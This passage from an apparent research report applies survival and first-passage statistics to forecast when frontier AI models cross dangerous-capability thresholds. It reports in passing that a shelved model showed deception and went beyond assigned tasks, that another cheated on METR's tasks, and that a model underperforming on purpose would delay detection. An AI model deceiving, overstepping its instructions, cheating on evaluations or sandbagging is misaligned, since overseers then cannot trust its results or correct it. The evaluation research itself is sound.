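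Hindsight can also make lead times look too short. If researchers look for early signs only after a crossing, their data leave out false alarms and spells that are still open, so the estimate has the same downward bias as an average of finished cases. But a researcher who searches far enough back can nearly always find something that looks like an early sign, which lengthens the estimated lead time. The only reliable protection is to write down what counts as an indicator before the crossing.

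### Crossings in models that nobody releases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company's head of safety systems explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond its assigned tasks without asking for directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks without human assistance.

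The decision left a gap in the public record of another threshold, OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model can speed up AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, reports that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached it. OpenAI's system card for its next flagship, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November with a High rating. Its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), calls it "the first model we are deploying externally" at that level, so OpenAI had not rated GPT-6 Astra High.

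The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High first, and GPT-6.1 Astra came between the two. There is no public evidence that Astra reached High. If it did, the crossing happened by 28 September, at least 50 days before the publicly recorded one. An outside analyst would then record a lead time of 131 days for a hypothetical warning issued on 9 July, when the true lead time was at most 81 days.

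OpenAI normally publishes a safety card when it releases a model. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller relative of the shelved model. If a developer shelves a model that has crossed a threshold and releases no successor, the spell stays open indefinitely in the published record. An outside analyst would right-censor it at the last published rating. Standard methods would then assume that this spell was no closer to ending than any other open spell, although it had already ended.

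If the hazard is constant, a share w of crossings happen in models that outsiders never see, and the analyst censors those spells at the moment of crossing, the estimated hazard is (1 − w) times the true one. When w is a quarter, a true mean lead time of 7.5 months would be estimated as 10 months. The error is larger if the analyst keeps counting exposure after the hidden crossing.

OpenAI gave the model's behaviour, not a capability rating, as its reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The censoring is informative only if that behaviour is correlated with the capability. This is plausible for self-improvement, because a model that can work longer without help is more useful for research and also has more chances to exceed its instructions. But one shelved model is not enough to establish the correlation. Developers also drop disappointing models. The spells for those models were less likely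 than others to end soon, so censoring them makes lead times look too short.

Pauses in training create a similar problem. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. One reason was preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model gains no ability from a run that is on hold, so if developers pause when a threshold seems near, the calendar time to a crossing grows just when the hazard would have been highest. An estimate of this time from their record would be too long for a developer that does not pause.

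Even when a model is released, the release date is a late marker of when it became capable. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, SecureBio received access to Astra on 26 October, 22 days before the release. An analyst could also date Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity to either 7 August or 1 September, the dates of OpenAI's two assessments. OpenAI began to monitor all use of Astra with tools after the first assessment, so the earlier date is more relevant for risks inside the company.

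### Tests that miss a crossing

The calculations so far assume that a test always finds a capability that is present. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models tests that can miss one. The paper places danger on a single scale, y. A model's true level, yₜ, is hidden and rises over time. Each test checks for danger at one level. Tests for levels above yₜ never detect danger, and tests for lower levels can miss it. The evaluators' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can be too low but never too high.

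The test sensitivity r(y) measures the quality of the tests at level y. It is the rate at which they detect danger at that level, given that they have detected nothing higher. Statisticians call such a rate a reverse hazard. It applies as long as no test has succeeded as we move down the scale from yₜ, just as an ordinary hazard applies as long as a spell has not ended as we move forward in time.

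Let F(y) be the probability that the estimate is y or lower, and f(y) its density. The definition of the reverse hazard is r(y) = f(y) / F(y), which is the derivative of log F(y). Since the estimate cannot exceed yₜ, F(yₜ) = 1. Integrating from y up to yₜ gives

F(y) = exp(−∫ᵧ^{yₜ} r(u) du).

This has the same form as the survival function. The estimate stays at or below y only if every test between y and yₜ misses. For a capability threshold y*, the probability that the evaluators have detected a crossing is therefore

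1 − exp(−∫_{y*}^{yₜ} r(u) du).

The probability of detection is zero when an AI model crosses the threshold and grows only as the model moves further past it. Under this assumption, detection is always late, and tests set just above the threshold shorten the delay the most.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5 and progress of one level per time step. With equally sensitive tests at every level, the expected lag between crossing the threshold and detecting it is 0.5 steps. With a quarter of that sensitivity, the expected lag is 1.5 steps, and there is just under a 10% chance that the tests still haven't detected the crossing when the model reaches the top of the scale. These numbers do not come from real tests.

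They then let the sensitivity drop sharply above level 6, as it might if evaluators lacked the money to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing is still only about 10% with the better tests, but rises to about 40% with the weaker ones. The expected lag for the weaker tests falls to 1.27 steps, but this figure leaves out the crossings they miss, so the fall is not an improvement. When missed crossings are counted, the weaker tests take 2.9 steps to reach a 50% chance of detection, compared with 1.4 steps if their sensitivity doesn't drop.

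Moving the threshold above the level where tests become sparse raises the chance of a miss to over 80%, even for the developer with the better tests. If evaluators concentrate the tests well above the threshold, they will probably still detect the crossing, but the expected lag grows by about one step and they see little of the approach.

Late detection and missed crossings both make recorded lead times too long. If a time step takes three months, a lag of 1.5 steps adds 4.5 months to a spell with the right start date. A missed crossing leaves the spell open, so the analyst keeps adding exposure after the event. Testing more often is no substitute for better tests, because repeating the same tests on the next AI model does not necessarily help. In this model of testing, results carry over from one time step to the next, so only new tests or newly reached levels add information.

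Bova and colleagues expect competition to make the problem worse. A developer may invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back as commercial pressure grows. Its estimates would be accurate for a while and then quickly fall behind the models, possibly just after the models cross the threshold, when observers have come to trust the estimates. A team with a release deadline may also dismiss a real detection as a false positive, which adds a delay that the formula leaves out.

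The single scale is the model's most doubtful simplification. Severe harm may require several abilities at once, such as long-range planning and skill at deception, and an AI system can be strong in one and weak in another. If two tests each have an 80% chance of detecting a different necessary ability, and their errors are independent, evaluators have only a 64% chance of detecting both. Tests of different abilities may also have no correct order of severity, and without one the "highest level detected" has no clear meaning.

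Leaving out false positives matters at least as much for lead times. Some of the three precautionary declarations in the record may be false positives, which end a spell too early. If each quarterly test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the apparent hazard rises by about 0.017 per month, and a true mean lead time of 7.5 months looks like 6.6. False positives and missed crossings could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured how common either is. Bova and colleagues examined published evaluations by two testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, and concluded that inferring test sensitivity from such results would require further experiments to calibrate the tests. An AI model that deliberately underperforms when tested would make those experiments harder and its crossing look later than it was.

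## Benchmark lifetimes and capability trends: more data, but a changing pace

Three declared crossings are too few to show whether lead times are getting shorter. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, offer far more events, because models keep improving until a test can no longer distinguish the best of them. Researchers could treat each benchmark's useful life as a spell and fit a duration model to dozens of cases.

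### When a benchmark wears out

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call the benchmark stagnated. Better models may spread the scores on a stagnated benchmark out again.

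Their index compares the gap between the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ with the size of gap that chance could produce on a test of n items:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n], and index = exp(−R²).

An index near 1 means that the top five models are practically tied. Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation as high from an index of 0.7 and very high from 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly.

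Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. The index is 0.86 (high) on a test of 400 items but 0.47 (moderate) on a test of 10,000. Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests were less saturated, and part of that result follows from the formula. The result is still useful to test designers because larger tests can detect smaller differences, but it doesn't mean that larger tests are harder.

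The count of 29 also depends on how the standard error is calculated. The usual formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate. Dividing by n would lower the index for the 400-item test from 0.86 to 0.05. When they divided by n for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% remained in the same one of five categories. A duration model requires data on whether the event has happened, which a stable ranking does not provide.

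The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models that all score about 30% can therefore produce a high index, so some of the 29 benchmarks may have stagnated rather than saturated. In that case, the "event" could reverse when a better model appears.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a regression that included other properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

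### What a single snapshot can show

Akhtar and colleagues checked each benchmark's saturation status only once, so every spell is either left-censored (already saturated) or right-censored (not yet saturated), and no duration is known exactly. This is called current-status data. A benchmark of age a at the snapshot contributes 1 − S(a) to the likelihood if it is saturated and S(a) if it is not.

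Observing the benchmarks in a single snapshot loses little precision if the hazard is constant. If all 60 benchmarks had been exactly as old as the median benchmark lifetime on the day of the snapshot, the standard error of the log hazard would be 0.19, compared with 0.18 if researchers had followed each benchmark continuously up to that day.

But the hazard does not look constant. Suppose the benchmarks under two years old averaged 12 months in age, and those over five years old averaged 75 months. Under a constant hazard, the 43% of younger benchmarks that were saturated would imply a mean lifetime of 21 months, while the 55% of older ones would imply 95 months.

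One explanation is that the hazard falls with age, or that some benchmarks never saturate. Another is that models now improve faster, so recent benchmarks saturate sooner than older ones did. A snapshot cannot separate these explanations, because on any one day a benchmark's release date determines its age. The selection of benchmarks may matter too. Akhtar and colleagues required an up-to-date leaderboard, and at least five appearances for benchmarks taken from developers' reports. A benchmark that models mastered within months, and that developers then dropped, could easily be missing.

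Dated leaderboards would solve much of this problem. With them, a researcher could calculate the index every month, record when it first passed 0.7, and compare benchmarks released in different years at the same age.

### From a solved benchmark to a dangerous model

ARC-AGI was among the expert-made benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues found unsaturated despite long exposure. Its third version, a set of interactive puzzles, had a short lifetime by one measure. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment and the best AI models scored under 1%. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November.

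That result came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The spell therefore ended after about eight months if the event is a perfect score on any setup, but was still open if the score must come from the standard one. Neither result is enough to make the benchmark saturated by Akhtar and colleagues' definition, which depends on the five best models.

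That definition also makes saturation a poor proxy for the arrival of a dangerous capability. The danger begins with the first model that can do the harmful thing, but a benchmark saturates only when the fifth-best model catches up with the best. If one developer is far ahead, its model can become dangerous long before the benchmark saturates. A benchmark can also saturate while models are still weak, if it is small or noisy or if models learn its quirks without gaining the ability it is supposed to measure.

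Benchmark lifetimes also depend on how hard designers make the test. A designer who wants a test to last will choose questions that current models cannot answer, and can make them as hard as time and money allow. Developers define a capability threshold by the harm a model could do, and that threshold may be only slightly or far beyond what today's models can do. A mean benchmark lifetime, whether 21 months or 95, is therefore not an estimate of mean lead time. Benchmarks can still help show whether the pace of progress is changing.

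### Time horizons and the changing pace

A process is nonstationary if its event rates change over calendar time. The clearest evidence of this in AI comes from METR, the testing organisation whose evaluations Bova and colleagues examined. METR gives models software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and compares their results with how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model is expected to complete with 50% probability.

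In January 2026, METR (2026) published version 1.1 of its estimates. The longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223 days, using the older set of tasks), but about every 131 days since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161 days).

Slightly more than half of the difference between 196 and 131 days comes from changes to the task set. On the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. METR then added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, which lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. The new set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and relies on estimates for the rest.

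Poleg, who tracks METR's results, puts the figures at about 188 days overall and 129 since 2023, using models released up to April 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) also uses 129 days and labels its projections an extrapolation, not a forecast.

Other evidence suggests a much sharper change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its main estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a 1.9-fold acceleration, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since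 October 2025* (2026), which adds that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The acceleration is hard to see in the time horizons, whose doubling time since 2023 fell only from 131 to 129 days. A trend fitted to more than three years of data responds slowly to a change in the last six months. Between the two estimates, METR also corrected a modelling error, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its March note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026).

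These differences affect lead times. Suppose an indicator appears when the best model has a time horizon of one hour, and a regulator believes the capability threshold corresponds to eight hours. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings.

| Assumed doubling time | Days from 1 hour to 8 hours |
|---|---|
| 196 days (2019–2025) | 588 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 393 |
| 131 days at first, each doubling a tenth shorter than the last | 355 |
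| 88.6 days (since 2024) | 266 |
| 44.3 days (twice the pace since 2024) | 133 |

The last row assumes that growth in time horizons sped up as much as METR estimates for capabilities in general, which nobody has shown. The other rows use only published trends and a mild acceleration, and their lead times still vary by more than a factor of two.

If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, the total time for three doublings changes little, but the effect grows with each further doubling. Six doublings would take 614 days instead of 786. The assumption also implies an infinite time horizon after 1,310 days, so it can only be an approximation for a limited period. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential trend fitted better than a linear or a hyperbolic one. A hyperbolic curve also reaches infinity in finite time. However, the comparison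 covers only models released up to March 2025.

The pace could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, argues that progress sped up in 2024 because developers were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. This training cannot keep growing so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of the compute budget, so the essay forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. A regulator who extrapolated from the recent acceleration would then predict dates for threshold crossings that are too early.

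### Equal multiples and unequal steps

The example treats each doubling as the same amount of progress. METR's standard method makes a similar assumption about tasks. If p is the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, the method fits

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(α/β). Each doubling of the human time lowers the model's log odds of success by β, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

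Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂ t with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that shows how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes a person. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Half-hour tasks were therefore hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, and going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than a version of METR's method on all 12 of the paper's measures.

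An alert at 2 minutes and a threshold at 30 minutes would be 3.9 doublings apart. At 131 days per doubling, a regulator would expect 512 days of warning, but a small gain in ability could move a model most of the way from 2 minutes to 30. The step from one hour to eight lies outside the flat region, so the critique largely does not apply to that example. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and their estimates for the strongest models nearly match the standard ones. They warn that the curve could be flat or steep again for tasks longer than the current ones.

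They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). A regulator can therefore track ability on its own scale and avoid the flat region, though the resulting number is harder to interpret.

Another re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less reliable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of the trend is therefore better known than any model's position on it, and a lead time depends on both.

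### Recent data, calendar time or compute

The simplest response to a changing pace is to discard old data. This reduces bias but leaves fewer events. Suppose there are n crossings a year and the logarithm of the hazard rises by r a year. An estimate from the last W years lags behind the current log hazard by about rW/2, and its standard error is about 1/√(nW). The combined error is smallest when

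W = (2 / (nr²))^(1/3).

The threshold record has about two crossings a year. If the hazard doubles every year, r is 0.69 and the best window is about 15 months. Even the best window would contain only two or three crossings, and the resulting estimate would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.1. With 20 crossings a year, the best window would be seven months and the typical error would be a factor of 1.4.

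An analyst can instead keep all the data and add the calendar date s as a covariate:

h(t, s) = h₀(t) × exp(bs).

Here t is still the time since the warning, and b measures how fast the hazard changes from year to year. Within one spell, t and s advance together, so distinguishing a hazard that rises with time since the warning from one that rises across all spells as AI improves requires spells that begin on different dates. Three of the five spells in the threshold record began within about a month of each other in early 2025.

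Estimating b also takes many events or a long period. To have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard that doubles every year, a researcher would need about 87 crossings spread evenly over 18 months, 22 over three years, or eight over five years. Clauset met the same difficulty with rare events in centuries of war data. Benchmarks go back nearly a decade and could provide enough cases if somebody recorded the dates on which they saturated. An analyst could then estimate b from benchmarks and use it in the model of dangerous thresholds.

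This would work only if dangerous abilities speed up in proportion to ordinary ones. Evidence from cybersecurity gives some reason for caution. The UK government AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling roughly every eight months, a figure it describes as an upper bound. Its data end in October 2025 and rely on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take humans. METR's doubling time since 2023 is a little over four months, so the two trends could imply quite different lead times for the same gap.

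Both of these remedies measure the wait in months. But a model doesn't improve merely because time passes, so another option is to use a clock that advances with the computing power spent on training. If C is the number of times that training compute has doubled since the warning, and the hazard per doubling is a constant κ, then

S = exp(−κC).

With κ at 0.5, the chance that a spell outlasts two doublings of compute is 37%, whether those doublings take six months or two years. The hazard per month rises when developers buy chips faster and falls to zero when training stops.

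OpenAI's pauses show why the choice of clock matters. After the two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning in August 2026, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A calendar clock counts these 25 days as ordinary exposure, whereas a compute clock slows or stops. Because the September pause also stopped evaluation, a crossing shortly before it would have gone unnoticed until testing resumed.

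A clock that counts only hardware is also flawed, because it leaves out improvements from better training methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons (range 31% to 71%) and compute for the rest. In the 393-day example, pauses totaling 25 days would add 25 days to the lead time if all progress stopped, but about 14 if work on software continued as usual.

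Analysts can combine the two sources of progress in a measure called effective compute, which multiplies hardware by software efficiency. But Tadepalli notes that published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, so two analysts could get very different readings from the same clock. Outsiders often don't know the hardware figures either. A compute clock is probably the best of these options for a developer with access to its own training records. A regulator without those records may have to use calendar time and subtract known pauses.

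### Modelling the score instead of the wait

Duration models discard most of the information in a test result. Google DeepMind's cyber spell, for example, stayed open while its models went from solving four hard challenges to solving 11. The main alternative is to model the score itself and calculate when it will first reach the threshold, which statisticians call the first-passage time.

Let X(t) be the score t years after the warning, measured in doublings of the time horizon. A simple model is

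X(t) = X(0) + μt + σW(t).

Here μ is the average progress per year, W(t) is a random walk in continuous time (known as Brownian motion), and σ sets how far the score wanders from its trend. With σ at 1, the score typically ends the first year about one doubling above or below the trend. If the threshold is d doublings above the starting score, the first-passage time has a mean of d/μ and a standard deviation of √(dσ²/μ³). The probability that the crossing happens by time t is

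F(t) = Φ((μt − d) / (σ√t)) + exp(2μd/σ²) × Φ(−(μt + d) / (σ√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The first term is the chance that the score is above the threshold at time t. The second covers scores that reached the threshold earlier and then fell back, which still count as crossings.

At one doubling every 131 days, μ is 2.79 doublings a year, and a threshold three doublings away has a mean lead time of 393 days, or 12.9 months. This happens to match the constant-hazard estimate from the threshold record, but the two models give different chances of a short warning. A developer that needs six months to respond would be too late 37% of the time under the constant hazard, compared with 2% under the first-passage model with σ at 1 and 19% with σ at 2.

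The difference comes from the developer knowing how far the current score is from the threshold. A constant hazard allows a crossing on the first day, whereas a score three doublings below the threshold takes time to reach it. The developer can also use the first-passage model to make an estimate before any AI model has crossed. METR's version 1.1 estimates cover 11 AI models that were the state of the art, and each adds information about μ. After every new test, the developer can recalculate d and the expected remaining wait.

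The smooth path is a simplification because the best available score rises in jumps when a developer finishes a new model. If a new model arrived every three months and the horizon doubled every 131 days, the average jump would be about 0.7 doublings. A developer whose score was half a doubling below the threshold could then cross it with its next model, so the effective lead time would be the time until that model finished training.

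A first-passage model is better than a duration model only if the score measures the dangerous ability (or something that rises closely with it), the test can still register improvement, and the developer knows which score corresponds to the threshold. An error in the score can remove most of the advantage. If the one-hour horizon in the example is too low by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the true distance to the threshold is 1.8 doublings and, with σ at 1, the chance that a six-month response comes too late rises from 2% to 36%. The error would cancel out if the developer had set the threshold using the same mistaken human times.

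### When the test tops out or nobody can place the threshold

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and that only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. The interval spans 2.7 doublings, or 353 days of progress at the pace since 2023. If a threshold were at 32 hours, the model might already have crossed it or be 250 days short of it. In June, METR could not produce a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on the tasks.

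A score at the top of a test is right-censored, like a spell that is still open. The model's ability is at least that high, so the analyst should use the probability of a score at or above the limit. If the limit is 16 hours, recording the score as exactly 16 hours makes progress appear to slow down and the remaining lead time appear longer. But even when the analyst treats the censoring correctly, the score doesn't show how far above the limit the model is. If most new models are above it, the analyst has little evidence except the old trend.

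Longer tasks help, though they may measure something different. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. If a dangerous capability depends on such judgement, a trend fitted to automatically graded coding tasks could reach the assumed threshold long before a model became dangerous.

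The meaning of the scale also becomes less certain for longer tasks. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) pointed out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require collaboration. METR has not defined precisely which tasks the set should represent, so different reasonable choices of longer tasks could give quite different trends.

Even a perfect score is not enough if nobody knows where the threshold lies, and no published result converts the harm in a developer's definition into hours of software work. Suppose that progress is perfectly steady but the threshold is at an unknown score B. The spell lasts as long as the score stays below B, so the survival function is

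S(t) = P(B > X(0) + μt).

If B is equally likely to be anywhere within the next six doublings, the mean lead time is again 393 days, but the chance of a lead time under six months is 23%. If B − X(0) instead follows an exponential distribution with a mean of three doublings, which makes shorter distances more likely, the result is exactly the constant-hazard model, and that chance is 37%. A constant hazard can therefore reasonably describe steady progress towards a threshold whose position is unknown.

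Researchers could also improve the estimate without waiting for more crossings. A trial that measured how much several models with different scores helped novices with a dangerous task could show roughly where on the scale the threshold lies. If the trial placed the threshold three doublings away, the chance that a six-month response would come too late could fall from 37% to between 2% and 19%, depending on how erratic progress is.

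## Experiments that measure lead time inside training runs

Researchers can also make up for the shortage of events by training a small model dozens of times under identical settings and recording when each run gains an ability. Nobody can rerun wars this way, and training frontier models dozens of times would cost far too much.

### Learning to copy

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured lead times for one simple ability, copying repeated text. When a text contains A B C and later A B again, a model with this ability predicts that C comes next. The ability relies on two kinds of attention head, the components through which a language model uses earlier words to predict the next one. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to each word's internal representation. An induction head uses that information to find the word that followed the current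 word last time, and raises the probability that the model predicts it again.

The previous-token head forms first, and copying depends on it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that disabling eight such heads in Pythia 1B, an open model with a billion parameters, cut its accuracy on a copying test from 4% to zero, while disabling random heads did not lower it. In one of two other models, however, disabling random heads caused most of the accuracy loss that disabling previous-token heads did.

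Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language with repeated passages, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values. An alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. Copying counted as present once repetition improved the model's predictions by 2 nats, making the correct word roughly seven times as probable, at two consecutive evaluations. Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975.

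The comparison rule used training loss, the measure of prediction error that developers already track. Howe chose the rule's threshold with hindsight so that it would perform as well as possible. The rule's median lead time was 50 steps, and in the worst case it raised the alarm 25 steps after the event.

### Equal ranking, unequal warning

Both rules had a rank correlation of 0.977 between alarm times and emergence times, where 1 means the two orders are identical. A rank correlation ignores how far apart the two times are. It would be 1 whether every alarm came exactly 50 steps before its event, 5,000 steps before, or 50 steps after. Loss reached its threshold early in runs where the model learned to copy early, because learning to copy made the loss fall. The loss rule therefore detected an event already in progress. Howe had committed in advance to comparing the rules by correlation alone,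 and concluded afterwards that this was the wrong measure.

A forecaster could also name a date before training starts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads form after about

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

words or word pieces of training text, where B is the number of text sequences per training step, C is their length and T is a constant. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986. The equation gives the same answer for all 30 of Howe's runs, so it cannot say which will learn first. But all 30 events fell within about 13% of step 6,525. Someone who had watched a few of these runs could have made a fairly good forecast for the next one on its first day, with far more notice than the precursor gives. What the precursor added was precision, since it narrowed the range from 1,750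 steps to 300.

Howe set that 300-step range using 15 of the runs, and it contained the event in all of the other 15. The same range also contained the event in all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

### Runs in which copying could not form

Lowering an alarm's threshold can lengthen its lead time, and an alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run has the longest lead possible. Howe's protocol therefore compares lead times only among alarm rules that go off in at most 5% of the runs in which the capability never arrives. With ten such runs, that limit allows no false alarms.

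All 30 ordinary runs learned to copy, so Howe had to build the negative cases. Ten runs used the same language without any repetition, which left nothing to copy. Five more used one-layer models, which cannot form the two-step mechanism. None of the 15 set off the alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but in this language the head is useless without it.

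Howe then built a language in which the next word depends partly on the previous one, so that a previous-token head is useful even to a model that never learns to copy. In ten runs where copying was again impossible, the head formed every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. Howe therefore required a second signal at the same evaluation, a small early improvement in copying itself. That signal was also unreliable alone, giving temporary false alarms in two of the ten runs that later learned to copy.

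| Runs in which copying could not form | False alarms, previous-token head alone | False alarms, both signals required |
|---|---|---|
| Simple language, no repetition | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Language built to mislead the rule | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

When copying did form in the misleading language, the combined rule ranked ten runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen the rule before these runs, but two earlier versions of the language had failed and were not used.

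Zero false alarms in ten runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Pooling all 33 negative runs in the study lowers that limit to 9%, but only if those runs resemble the ones that could trigger false alarms for a developer in practice. This condition matters a lot, because the misleading language took the original rule from no false alarms to only false alarms. Even with a reliably low false-alarm rate, a developer could not work out what share of alarms are correct without also knowing the base rate, as in conflict warning.

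Negative runs provide spells that are known never to end, which the record of AI thresholds lacks. Researchers can use them to estimate how often an indicator appears when the capability cannot follow, but not what share of real warnings are false, because the experimenter decides how many negative runs to include.

### A lead proportional to the wait

The 975-step lead depended on how fast the model was learning. Halving the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) made the lead 2.27 times as long, and halving the amount of data per step made it 2.35 times as long. In 80 runs across both languages and all settings, the alarm came at a nearly constant proportion of the time to emergence, with a median of 84.3%. The middle half of the runs lay between 82.5% and 86.5%, and the full range was 73.9% to 89.8%.

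If the alarm comes at step a, the event should therefore follow at about 1.19a, for a lead of 0.19a. Howe noticed this pattern only after the runs were finished, then tested it on five new runs at a different learning rate. All five events fell within the predicted range of 1.11a to 1.36a. This is weak support, because a range that contained the event only 55% of the time would still contain all five events one time in 20.

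In the 80 runs, every event came after training had continued past the alarm for another 11% to 35% of a. The hazard was close to zero at first and then rose steeply. A constant hazard cannot describe these lead times, because it would allow the event on the first step after the alarm.

Suppose an alarm comes at step 5,000 and the developer needs 500 more steps to respond. With a constant hazard and a mean lead of 930 steps, the response has a 42% chance of coming too late. At the proportions Howe observed, the shortest of the 80 leads would have been about 570 steps, so the developer would have responded in time in every run. If the model being trained still cannot copy at step 7,000, that would be evidence of a false alarm under the proportional rule, but with a constant hazard the expected wait would still be another 930 steps.

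Statisticians describe a proportional lead with an accelerated failure time model, in which a covariate stretches or compresses the clock:

S(t | a) = S₀(t / a).

Here S₀ is the survival function of the lead measured as a fraction of a. If the alarm comes at step 10,000 instead of 5,000, every lead doubles. An analyst who pooled fast and slow runs without dividing each lead by a would see widely scattered leads and might wrongly conclude that they were unpredictable. But measuring a requires a starting point. Training runs start at step zero, while a developer's progress toward a dangerous capability is spread over many models and has no obvious beginning.

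### Forecasts across model sizes

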